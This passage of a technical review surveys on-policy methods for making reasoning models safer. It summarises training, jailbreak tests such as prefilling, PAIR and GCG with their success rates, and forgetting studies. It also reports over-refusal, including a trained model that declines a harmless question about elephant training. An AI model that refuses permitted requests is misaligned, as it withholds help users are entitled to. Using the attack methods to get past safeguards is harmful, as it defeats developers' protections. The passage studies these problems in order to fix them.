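In a variant from September 2026, *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu put the unsafe reasoning in earlier turns of the conversation. They placed four invented exchanges before half of their training prompts. When the prompt was a harmful request, these exchanges contained unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers, but they still trained the models to respond safely to the final request. They then tested the models on harmful requests after 16 such exchanges. The table gives the percentages of safe traces and safe answers, in that order.

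| Training | Llama-based, 8B | Qwen3-based, 8B | Qwen2-based, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0 / 10.0 | 6.3 / 10.3 | 5.5 / 10.8 |
| SFT with exposure | 46.3 / 78.5 | 67.5 / 90.0 | 16.0 / 56.8 |
| GRPO | 11.8 / 86.0 | 13.5 / 88.8 | 8.5 / 19.5 |
| GRPO with exposure | 56.8 / 99.3 | 92.5 / 97.5 | 98.5 / 99.8 |

Exposure to unsafe text made both the traces and the answers safer, so practice in unsafe states does not necessarily encourage unsafe reasoning. SFT with exposure produced safe traces more often than GRPO without exposure on all three models, and safe answers more often on two of them. In this test, seeing unsafe contexts during training often mattered more than training on the student's current output.

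The advantage shrank when the attack differed from training. On a test that put unsafe text at the start of the trace, exposure raised the share of safe answers by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points in models trained with GRPO, and changed it by between −0.8 and +5.6 points in models trained with SFT. Zhou and colleagues' results also confirm that a model can reason unsafely and still give a safe answer. After 16 exchanges, the Llama-based model trained with GRPO and exposure answered safely 99.3% of the time, but at least 42% of its responses combined a safe answer with an unsafe trace.

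## Experiments with a teacher that corrects the model's own traces

A reward for the final answer can teach a model to recover from unsafe reasoning only if the model sometimes recovers by chance. On-policy distillation doesn't require this, because the teacher's next-token probabilities provide a training target even in states where the student always fails. The method has done well in most tests, but much of the gain depends on the teacher's instruction and on the first few dozen tokens of the trace.

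### The objective and its two directions

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues developed the method for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models: Learning from Self-Generated Mistakes* (2024). One round of safety training with this method goes as follows.

1. The student writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with no special instruction.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, an extra instruction $c$ and the student's text. It writes nothing itself, but computes its next-token probabilities at every position.
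3. The update moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the algorithm discards the old ones.

With $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $D$ for a measure of how far apart two distributions are, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

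DAgger, the method's closest relative, would instead record one correct action per state and keep all the old data.

The choice of $D$ affects what the student learns. The forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when a token is likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student. The reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$, weights by the student's probability instead, so it is large when a token is likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher.

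Suppose a trace has begun to plan a harmful answer, and the next word is either "Then", which continues the plan, or "But", which turns away from it. The student gives "But" a probability of 1% and the teacher gives it 90%. Forward KL is 3.8 and reverse KL is 2.2, but the difference in their gradients matters more. The gradient of forward KL raises the student's score for "But" about 13 times as strongly (0.89 against 0.07), because the gradient of reverse KL is multiplied by the student's 1%. Forward KL is therefore better suited to teaching a refusal that the student almost never produces. Reverse KL also penalizes a loss of variety less. If the teacher gives two continuations equal probability, a student that always picks the same one has a reverse KL of only 0.69 but an infinite forward KL.

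In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute a version that takes less compute to a 2025 post by Kevin Lu and the company Thinking Machines Lab. This version scores only the token the student picked, and the reward for that token is the difference between the teacher's and the student's log probabilities. At each position, the average effect is the same as that of the reverse divergence, but any single update depends on which token the student picked.

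### A copy of the student as its own teacher

Fu and colleagues call their method OPSA. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student. It receives a safety instruction with harmful prompts and an instruction to answer directly and never refuse with harmless ones. The loss weights forward and reverse KL equally.

A weak instruction would leave the teacher and student in agreement, so the student would have nothing to learn. Fu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and ranked them by teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts for which an instruction changes the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. The chosen instruction allows only a brief refusal that offers no safer alternatives or academic discussion.

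Fu and colleagues also trained three models with each of three instructions, to check that the share of answers an instruction flips predicts the safety score after training. The score is 100 minus the average of three harmful-response rates and two over-refusal rates. On Qwen3-0.6B, the mildest instruction flipped 11% of answers and led to a score of 64.2, while the strictest flipped 77.5% and led to a score of 84.4. In the other two models, the strictest instruction scored 10 and 12 points higher than the mildest. Three instructions are too few for the ranking to be strong evidence, but the differences are large. Fu and colleagues report that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly, but in their averages it did. On Qwen3-0.6B, refusals of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak rose from 0.3% with the mildest instruction to 23.5% with the strictest.

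The main comparison is with ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes the student on refusals that an earlier copy of it wrote. The table gives ThinkSafe's result followed by OPSA's, in per cent.

| Model | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 | 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 | 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 83.3 / 86.6 |
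| R1-Distill, 1.5B | 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 | 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill, 8B | 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 | 71.1 / 71.8 |

OPSA gained an average of 4.00 points on the safety score and 3.04 points in reasoning across the five models. More than half of the reasoning gain came from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. OPSA kept its safety advantage with a tenth of the training prompts, leading ThinkSafe by 8.3 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 on the 1.5B distillation.

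Fu and colleagues then attacked the models using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the prefilling attack, the trace starts with a sentence announcing clear instructions for the user. This attack succeeded less often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on every model. With OPSA, the success rate was 3.6% on the 1.5B distillation (14.3% with ThinkSafe), 0.4% on the 8B distillation (8.2% with ThinkSafe), and zero on the two larger Qwen3 models. This improvement is expected, because early in OPSA training the student itself writes many compliant openings and the teacher corrects them. But the attack inserts only one sentence, so the result is little evidence of how well the models recover from a long unsafe trace.

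OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its requests. The attack's success rate was 12.8% with OPSA and 8.6% with ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B, and 33.8% and 25.8% on Qwen3-0.6B. PAIR searches for prompts unlike those in training, and on-policy sampling covers only the states that the training prompts lead to.

A third attack used each of 113 human-written jailbreak templates three times per request. Against Qwen3-8B, its average success rate was 1.4% with ThinkSafe and 0.7% with OPSA. But at least one of the 339 attempts succeeded for 90.6% of requests with ThinkSafe and 61.6% with OPSA. These higher rates are closer to the actual risk, because an attacker needs only one success.

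### The instruction as a rival explanation

Fu and colleagues present the ThinkSafe comparison as a test of on-policy supervision, because both methods use the same prompts and the student's own text. But the methods differ in their teachers' instructions as well as in their training signal. OPSA's instruction for harmful prompts came from a search for the most effective wording. For harmless prompts, OPSA's teacher is told never to refuse, while ThinkSafe's teacher gets no instruction. This difference alone could explain OPSA's lower over-refusal in four of the five models.

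The instruction is a serious alternative explanation because its effects are so large. Replacing the mildest instruction with the strictest changed OPSA's safety score by 10 to 20 points, while replacing ThinkSafe with OPSA changed the score by 4 on average. Lee and colleagues' results on Qwen3-0.6B also support this explanation, since ThinkSafe and on-policy self-distillation nearly tied when both relied on a refusal instruction. Fu and colleagues found a gap of 5.5 points on the same model, using their own score. The two groups also used different tests and fine-tuning methods, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference between their results.

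A cleaner experiment would train one copy of the student on a fixed set of its early responses, using the teacher's probabilities on them, and another copy on fresh responses. The teacher, instruction and loss would be the same for both copies, and only the age of the responses would differ.

### Why the signal is strongest in the first ten tokens

Fu and colleagues base their diagnosis on the finding that the student and the safety-prompted teacher differ most early on, which does not fit well with the idea that safety fails in late states. Much of the difference was in words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and in formatting marks that open a structured one.

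The measurement covers one model with 0.6 billion parameters and only the first 512 positions, so it leaves most of a long trace unexamined. It is also an average per position, while the loss is a sum over positions. If the difference were on average 20 times as large in the first ten positions as in the next 500, the later positions would still contribute two and a half times as much to the total.

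A small divergence between teacher and student late in a trace may mean that the student's text is fine by then, or that the teacher's predictions have started to follow the student's unsafe text. In the second case, the teacher has stopped correcting a trace that still needs correction. Telling the two cases apart requires letting the teacher continue the trace and checking whether it ends safely.

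Training with OPSA reduced the early divergence more than ThinkSafe did, which Fu and colleagues take as support for their account. But OPSA minimises almost the same quantity, with the same teacher, so this result is unsurprising.

### How long a teacher can still rescue a trace

Liu and colleagues tested whether a real teacher can recover from a student's unsafe partial trace, as DAgger's guarantee requires. They measured the teacher rescue rate, which is the probability that a response ends up safe when the student writes the first $t$ tokens and the instructed teacher writes the rest. The rate fell steeply as $t$ increased. Late in a trace, the teacher is therefore often no longer an expert in DAgger's sense, and training on its probabilities can reinforce the student's unsafe reasoning.

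Their method, EOPSA, uses the rescue rate to limit the length of the student's rollouts. Every 50 steps, it measures the rate on held-out prompts for prefixes of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, then caps rollouts at the longest prefix with a rate of at least 75%. In the training run that Liu and colleagues trace, rollouts started at 128 tokens, which implies that the rate was below 75% at both 256 and 1,024 tokens. By step 50, the rate at 1,024 tokens had passed 75%, so rollouts could be that long. By step 200, it exceeded the rate at which the teacher answered safely on its own.

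The teacher never changed during this run, so the rise must have come from the student. Let $h_t$ be the share of student prefixes that are unsafe after $t$ tokens and $g_t$ the share of these that the teacher rescues. If the teacher never spoils a safe prefix, the rescue rate is

$$\mathrm{TRR}_t = 1 - h_t\,(1 - g_t).$$

The rate rises when the student produces fewer unsafe prefixes, even if the teacher is no better at correcting them. When half of the prefixes are unsafe, a rate of 75% means that the teacher fails on half of the unsafe ones. The threshold limits how often the student trains on a bad correction, but a teacher that passes it may still be unable to handle a long unsafe trace.

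The rates also fall with length partly because many responses to harmful prompts would already include the harmful answer after 1,024 tokens, leaving nothing to rescue. Without a tight limit on length, Qwen3-1.7B's responses in training averaged 654 tokens, including both trace and answer. These rates therefore describe traces of a few hundred tokens. If a model reasons for several thousand tokens before it answers, the teacher might keep its influence longer or lose it just as early.

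To test the effect of rollout length, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with several fixed length limits. The table shows the time spent generating rollouts and the average share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely on four tests. Before training, that share was 54.4%.

| Limit on rollouts (tokens) | Safe responses (%) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80.3 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 83.3 | 0.23 |
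| 128 | 84.2 | 0.26 |
| 512 | 85.1 | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 82.8 | 0.42 |
| Adaptive | 86.1 | 0.28 |

The first row is more revealing about exposure bias than the last two, which Liu and colleagues emphasise. Training on only the first 32 tokens of the student's traces achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the adaptive limit did. For this teacher and these tests, late states were a minor part of what the student had to learn, as Fu and colleagues' measurements would suggest. However, every trace started directly after a harmful request, as in the tests of short demonstrations.

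Differences of a point or two between the longer limits may be noise. In a separate test of the threshold, with EOPSA's other component switched on, 83.8% of responses were safe at a 25% threshold, compared with 91.2% at the usual 75%. Removing the adaptive limit allows even longer rollouts, yet 89.2% of responses were safe without it. If unreliable late corrections were the only factor, removing the limit should have done no better than loosening the threshold to 25%.

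### Training on two per cent of the tokens

EOPSA's other component discards most of the teacher's corrections. When Liu and colleagues looked at where teacher and student disagreed, about 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence, and most of these had no bearing on safety. The teacher might prefer "handle" to "approach", for example, merely because the instruction had changed its style. They sorted the disagreements by the most probable word of each model and kept three kinds:

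- **Pivot:** the teacher turns away from the task, for instance with "But" where the student has "Then".
- **Intent:** the teacher starts to examine the request, for instance with "check" where the student has "make".
- **Risk:** either model's top word is about harm or refusal, such as "illegal".

GPT-4o compiled the word lists from sample traces before training. On held-out examples, the resulting rules agreed with human labels 95.1% of the time about whether a token was relevant to safety. EOPSA computes its loss, a forward KL divergence, only on the tokens these rules mark as relevant, which make up about 2% of the total.

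On Qwen3-1.7B, the filter increased the share of safe responses more than the adaptive limit on length did. Full-length distillation without either component reached 83.5% safe responses, the adaptive limit alone 86.1%, the filter alone 89.2%, and both together 91.2%. Training on intent tokens alone, fewer than one for every two rollouts, reached 89.3%.

EOPSA divides the loss by the number of tokens it keeps, so each one counts for more and the training is less sparse than the token count implies. The choice of tokens also matters less than these figures suggest. With rollouts of 128 tokens, training on a random 2% of positions raised safe responses from 54.4% to 80.4%. Training on the 2% with the largest divergence raised them to 85.3%, and training on the safety-related 2% raised them to 90.0%. Even training on function words such as "the" and "of" raised them to 75.6%. Training the model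 towards an instructed copy of itself, almost anywhere in the early trace, is apparently enough to produce most of the improvement.

The next table compares EOPSA with other methods. Each cell has the average share of safe responses, then average reasoning accuracy, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 66.7 |
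| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 64.8 |
| GRPO | 83.7 / 60.0 | 95.1 / 71.9 | 85.4 / 65.7 |
| Full-length self-distillation | 83.5 / 60.5 | 94.2 / 73.9 | 75.6 / 66.1 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 66.7 |

Full-length self-distillation and EOPSA use the same data, teacher and number of steps, so the two components account for the gap between them, which is over 20 points on the DeepSeek model. Dense supervision gives the model a target in every state, but this helps only if enough of the targets are good. On its own, dense supervision was no safer than GRPO's single score per response, and on the DeepSeek model it was ten points less safe.

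The comparison with OPSA is less controlled, because OPSA ran with its official settings, a different instruction and far more data. EOPSA processed 6,400 rollouts, while OPSA's standard recipe of three passes over 40,000 prompts produces about 120,000 rollouts. This difference in data explains most of the reported reductions of 94% in rollout time and 97% in training time. On equal data, EOPSA took 49% less rollout time and 28% less training time than full-length distillation. It also worked on larger models than most research in this area uses. On Qwen3-32B, safe responses rose from 74.0% to 99.7%, and reasoning accuracy fell by about a third of a percentage point.

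Resistance again varied with the attack. On 100 harmful prompts, Qwen3-4B trained with EOPSA resisted every PAIR attack. GCG was set up here to make the model start complying instead of writing its trace. EOPSA resisted 83% of these attacks and ThinkSafe 88%, while OPSA resisted only 63%, fewer than the untrained model's 79%. OPSA's resistance to an inserted sentence evidently does not extend to every attack on the opening of a response.

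Since the student ends up safer than its teacher, Liu and colleagues tried replacing the teacher with the improved student every 100 steps, without the length limit or the filter. Safe responses on Qwen3-1.7B rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but reasoning accuracy dropped from 60.5% to 55.4%. Repeatedly replacing the teacher seems to carry forward the student's changes in style along with its caution.

### Teachers that make answers short

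A safety instruction can make the teacher worse at answering. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, using vision-language models, which take both images and text. Their teacher is a copy of the student that sees a constitution, a written set of safety principles, and the loss is the reverse KL divergence between the two. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of safe responses on one test rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But on another test, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's for helpfulness in only 25% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change.

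Wen and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 50 questions and found that the responses were much shorter and more alike after training. When asked how circuses train elephants, for instance, the original model described the methods and criticised them, while the trained model began by saying that it could not help. The students' answers shared little wording with the constitution, which suggests that they were not copying it. The teacher already gave short, cautious, similar responses when it saw the constitution, and Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL then strengthened this tendency because it penalises the student for responses outside the teacher's narrow range.

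They formalise the problem with two directions in the model's space of meanings, one for expressiveness and one for the safety constraint, whose correlation is $\rho$. If a response lies a distance $d$ beyond the safety boundary, the update changes its expressiveness by roughly

$$v_H \approx \frac{\rho\, k}{1 - \rho^2}\, d,$$

where $k$ is the strength of the push back towards safety. At $\rho = 0$ nothing is lost, and at $\rho = -0.5$ about two-thirds of the push goes into making the response less expressive. The formula describes how pressure in one direction can spill into another. It doesn't explain why the two should conflict, because the derivation takes a negative $\rho$ as given.

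A variant that added forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain kept most of the helpfulness (45.9% of comparisons) but lost nearly all of the safety gain. Other comparisons of forward and reverse KL have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues got the best safety and reasoning with forward KL. On Qwen3-0.6B, Fu and colleagues found that forward KL led to fewer harmful responses than reverse KL (11.8% against 13.6%) but more over-refusal (10.3% against 8.5%).

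To avoid the collapse, Wen and colleagues retrain the teacher before distillation. They fine-tune it, with the constitution in its context, on two kinds of text. One is the original model's own responses, which preserve its style. The other is safe responses from stronger models, rewritten by the original model and sampled to match its usual lengths. With this teacher, the 4-billion-parameter student won 77.8% of comparisons for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness. The stronger models' responses add information that the plain constitution lacks, so not all of this gain comes from avoiding the collapse. When Wen and colleagues left out the model's own responses, safety stayed about the same but accuracy on a visual mathematics test fell from 72.7% to 64.6%, so self-written text again mattered more for preserving ability than for safety.

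OPSA could have the same problem, because its instruction is to give only a brief refusal. Harmfulness and refusal rates would not reveal it, since a curt refusal scores as well as a helpful explanation of why the model declines.

### Fresh and fixed text from one source of supervision

Consistency training offers another comparison of on-policy and off-policy supervision. It trains a model to behave the same way under two versions of a prompt, such as a harmful request with and without a jailbreak. In the usual method, the model answers the clean version once, before training, and is then fine-tuned to give those answers to the problematic version. In on-policy consistency training, the model responds to the problematic version during training, and the same model supervises that response while being shown the clean version.

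In tests on three model families, the on-policy version reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from 15.4% to 8.1%, while SFT reduced it to 11.2%. When an attacker adapted its jailbreaks to each model and sought kinds of harm absent from training, the on-policy models resisted about 99% of the jailbreaks and the SFT models resisted 87%. SFT also lowered scores on a mathematics test by up to 28 points, a loss that the on-policy version largely avoided. The same model supervised both versions, so better instruction is unlikely to explain the gap.

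*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) directly compared on-policy and off-policy training with an outside teacher. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned safety during pretraining, from web text that its developers had rewritten to be safer or turned into refusals. Later fine-tuning on harmless data often erodes ordinary safety training, but a model pretrained this way keeps its safety. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a standard model with the same architecture. In the on-policy arm, the student responded to prompts from the teacher's safety data and the teacher supervised each token. In the off-policy arm, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own responses. All versions also trained on the same ordinary instruction and safety data.

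The table shows the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests, before and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B with ordinary safety training | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| Student, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Student, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.2 | 5.2 |
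| Student, on-policy from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8 | 15.8 |

The on-policy and off-policy students looked equally safe until further training disturbed them, so a standard safety test before then would have missed the difference. On-policy sampling was not enough by itself, since a teacher without safety pretraining gave no protection (last row).

Shang and colleagues also examined places where the original student had written harmful words when continuing harmful prompts. On-policy distillation lowered the probability of those words far more than off-policy distillation did. This is close to what the exposure-bias account predicts, because the measurement uses the student's own states, and only on-policy distillation trained on such states.

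The two arms also differ in the direction of the KL divergence. The on-policy arm uses reverse KL, which directly penalises words that the student favours and the teacher does not, while the off-policy arm uses forward KL. This difference could explain the lower probability of harmful words, and perhaps the greater robustness. Running both arms with the same divergence would show whether it does. The student is also not a reasoning model, so the experiment tests the effect of authorship but does not test long traces.

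On-policy transfer also helped two larger Llama students. After fine-tuning, their attack success rates were 11.6% and 11.9%, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% with ordinary safety training. Shang and colleagues report no off-policy results for these two students. Even the small student had limited protection when the researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful question-and-answer pairs and tested the models on a separate set of harmful questions. With 10% harmful data, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time against the on-policy student and 57.4% against the one with ordinary safety training. From 20% upwards, the two were about equally unsafe, whereas SafeLM stayed at 23.2% with 20% harmful data.

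## Measurements of what on-policy safety training costs

On-policy training takes more computing time than SFT because the model generates new text throughout training. It may preserve abilities that SFT erodes, although researchers in 2026 disputed how much training on the model's own text contributes to this. A judge that scores the new text can also reward the wrong behaviour, and scoring the reasoning trace can make the trace less useful to people who monitor the model.

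### Computing time

Suppose a developer has 3,000 prompts, and a trace with its answer takes 4,000 tokens. One pass of SFT trains on 12 million tokens and generates none. One pass of reinforcement learning with eight rollouts per prompt generates 96 million tokens and then trains on all of them. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter and training on it takes about six, so reinforcement learning needs almost 11 times as much arithmetic. The gap in time can be even larger, because a model generates tokens one after another but can process a whole existing trace at once.

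If the developer also has to generate the SFT data, it does so only once. Over three passes, reinforcement learning would generate 288 million tokens, while ThinkSafe's frozen copy would generate 12 million. Shorter rollouts would reduce the number of tokens further. On-policy distillation with one 128-token rollout per prompt, EOPSA's starting length, would generate 384,000 tokens per pass.

Lee and colleagues compared running times on Qwen3-0.6B with two H100 GPUs. ThinkSafe took 3.05 hours, with 0.45 hours to generate its data and 2.6 hours to train. GRPO took 21.3 hours, so they claim that ThinkSafe needs about one-seventh of the time. On-policy self-distillation took 37.2 hours, about 12 times as long as ThinkSafe. Adding a KL penalty on harmless prompts raised ThinkSafe's total to 3.45 hours.

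These ratios may not hold for other models or settings. If an 8-billion-parameter guard checks every rollout of a 0.6-billion-parameter student, running the guard takes over three times as much arithmetic as generating the rollouts and training the student on them. This ratio falls as the student grows. On-policy self-distillation used no guard during training, yet it was the slowest method here, perhaps partly because it compared student and teacher over the whole vocabulary at every position. Liu and colleagues generated rollouts for a larger model in less than half an hour because they used far fewer and shorter ones.

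### Forgetting after reinforcement learning and SFT

Training a model on a new task can damage its existing abilities, which researchers call forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting after GRPO and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks such as general knowledge and programming. Because settings such as the learning rate affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task performance and forgetting. With GRPO, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as performance on the new task improved. SFT caused substantial forgetting, especially after training on mathematics.

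They attribute this to how far each method moves the model. A model can solve a task by writing in many ways, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model because it can only reinforce outputs the model already produces. SFT pulls the model towards whichever solution the demonstrations contain.

To test this, they trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The network outputs a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even number. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network initially gives 4 a probability of 0.4, 0 a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the remaining 0.5. The closest distribution with perfect accuracy doubles the first two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, at a KL distance of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from the original. SFT on examples that label every even number as 0 would also reach perfect accuracy, but at a distance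 of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. The KL lemma behind ThinkSafe applies the same reasoning to responses, with those a guard accepts corresponding to the correct digits.

In these networks, forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task $\tau$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

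A curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in the network's forgetting, regardless of the training method. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network by SFT on labels that minimised the KL divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. They also trained a model by SFT on outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and it forgot no more than the model that had produced the outputs. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the training data than on the algorithm.

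The theory supports this explanation less directly. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that reinforcement learning converges to the perfect solution with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. Their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. A perfect solution gives wrong answers zero probability, so this divergence is infinite if the original model could produce any wrong answer. In the digit experiments, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, but the theorem does not explain why either should.

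Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar difference between the two methods and included safety in their measure of forgetting. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. The SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task, followed by the average loss elsewhere, in percentage points.

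| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with GRPO lost almost no performance outside the trained task, except for the Llama model trained on instruction following. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not standardise rewards within a group, improved less on the trained task but also lost little performance elsewhere. Chen and colleagues conclude that the on-policy text protects the model from forgetting.

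This protection helps when a developer trains a safe model on ordinary tasks, but Yong and Bach's results for a model trained purely by reinforcement learning show that it doesn't guarantee safety. Chen and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which a model is trained on safety and might forget how to reason.

### How fresh the text has to be

Chen and colleagues also trained models by SFT on correct answers that the original model had written. These models still forgot much more than those trained with GRPO. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the current model wrote new training data at the start of each pass. This could be a compromise for safety training that uses less compute, since the model generates text once per pass instead of at every step.

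The failure of the fixed self-written data is hard to explain by KL divergence alone. The original model's own correct answers are the closest possible training target, so by Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning they should cause the least forgetting. Repeated training on a few fixed answers may have pushed the model past that target. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

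ThinkSafe also trains on fixed self-written text, yet it largely preserved reasoning. Its low learning rate may help explain this. Lee and colleagues used a tenth of Chen and colleagues' default rate and trained only LoRA's small add-on matrices. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting after SFT, but the models learned the new task less well, even with more passes over the data.

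The learning rate mattered most in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a controlled study of distillation. With the same divergence and learning rate, off-policy distillation caused less forgetting than on-policy distillation in nearly every comparison. With forward KL, lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting and barely changed accuracy on the new task, which was 71–73% under all conditions. With reverse KL, that accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%. Some earlier comparisons of SFT and on-policy training may therefore reflect their settings as well as the source of the training text.

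*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which SFT and on-policy distillation changed the model's output distribution by almost the same amount, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance after SFT and 95% after distillation. This suggests that the states used for training can matter even when the total change is similar, but it does not refute Shenfeld and colleagues' law, because the experiment did not use KL divergence to measure the change.

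A small change in the model on the new task also does not guarantee little forgetting on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting, but the bound uses the KL divergence between the old and new models on prefixes that the old model writes on the old task. To use this bound in safety training, a developer would have to compare the two models on other tasks, such as the old model's mathematics traces, as well as on refusals. Collecting these traces takes computing time, and the data for the old task may be private.

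Adding old data to SFT is another way to limit forgetting. In the simplified model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone eventually erases the old behaviour, while mixing in a share $\lambda$ of old data preserves a share $\lambda$ of the old behaviour. Reinforcement learning also preserves the old behaviour in this model, but its target explicitly includes that behaviour. ThinkSafe's self-written answers to harmless prompts play much the same role as the old data.

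### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

On-policy text doesn't protect a model's abilities if the teacher gives it unsuitable targets. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates the necessary change from the unnecessary one. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over outputs and $z$ its success rate, and let $B$ and $\alpha$ be the same quantities for the teacher. Write $K_+$ for the KL divergence between the two distributions among successful outputs, $K_-$ for the same among failed ones, and $d$ for the divergence that remains if one records only whether each output succeeds. Then

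$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,B) = d(z, \alpha) + z\,K_+ + (1-z)\,K_-.$$

The first term measures the change in the success rate, and the other two measure changes in which successful or failed outputs are likely. Suppose that success means a safe answer and that the teacher raises the rate from 50% to 90%. The first term is then $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. If the teacher also reverses the mix of flat refusals and gentler safe answers, as in the ThinkSafe example, the second term adds half of 1.76, or 0.88. The change in style then adds more to the KL divergence than the change in safety does. If forgetting follows KL divergence, the change in style causes extra forgetting, even though the student writes all the text.

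*CRISP* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason concisely, gives a more reassuring bound. The trained model differs from the original by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2} + \gamma$ in total variation. Here $\varepsilon$ is the remaining KL divergence between the student and the teacher, which is a copy of the original model given an instruction, and $\gamma$ is how much that instruction changes the original model's output. If the teacher receives a safety instruction only with harmful prompts, $\gamma = 0$ on mathematics. But the bound applies only to the prompts used to measure $\varepsilon$, and even $\varepsilon = 0.02$ allows a tenth of the output distribution to change. The argument also applies to SFT on text generated by the same teacher, provided the final fit is equally close, so it is not specific to on-policy training.

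Reasoning can deteriorate badly in practice. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied teacher models that see the solution to a mathematics problem. They first gave 100 hard problems to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with different amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

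| Help given to the model | Average score | Tokens per response | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Solution with its reasoning trace | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

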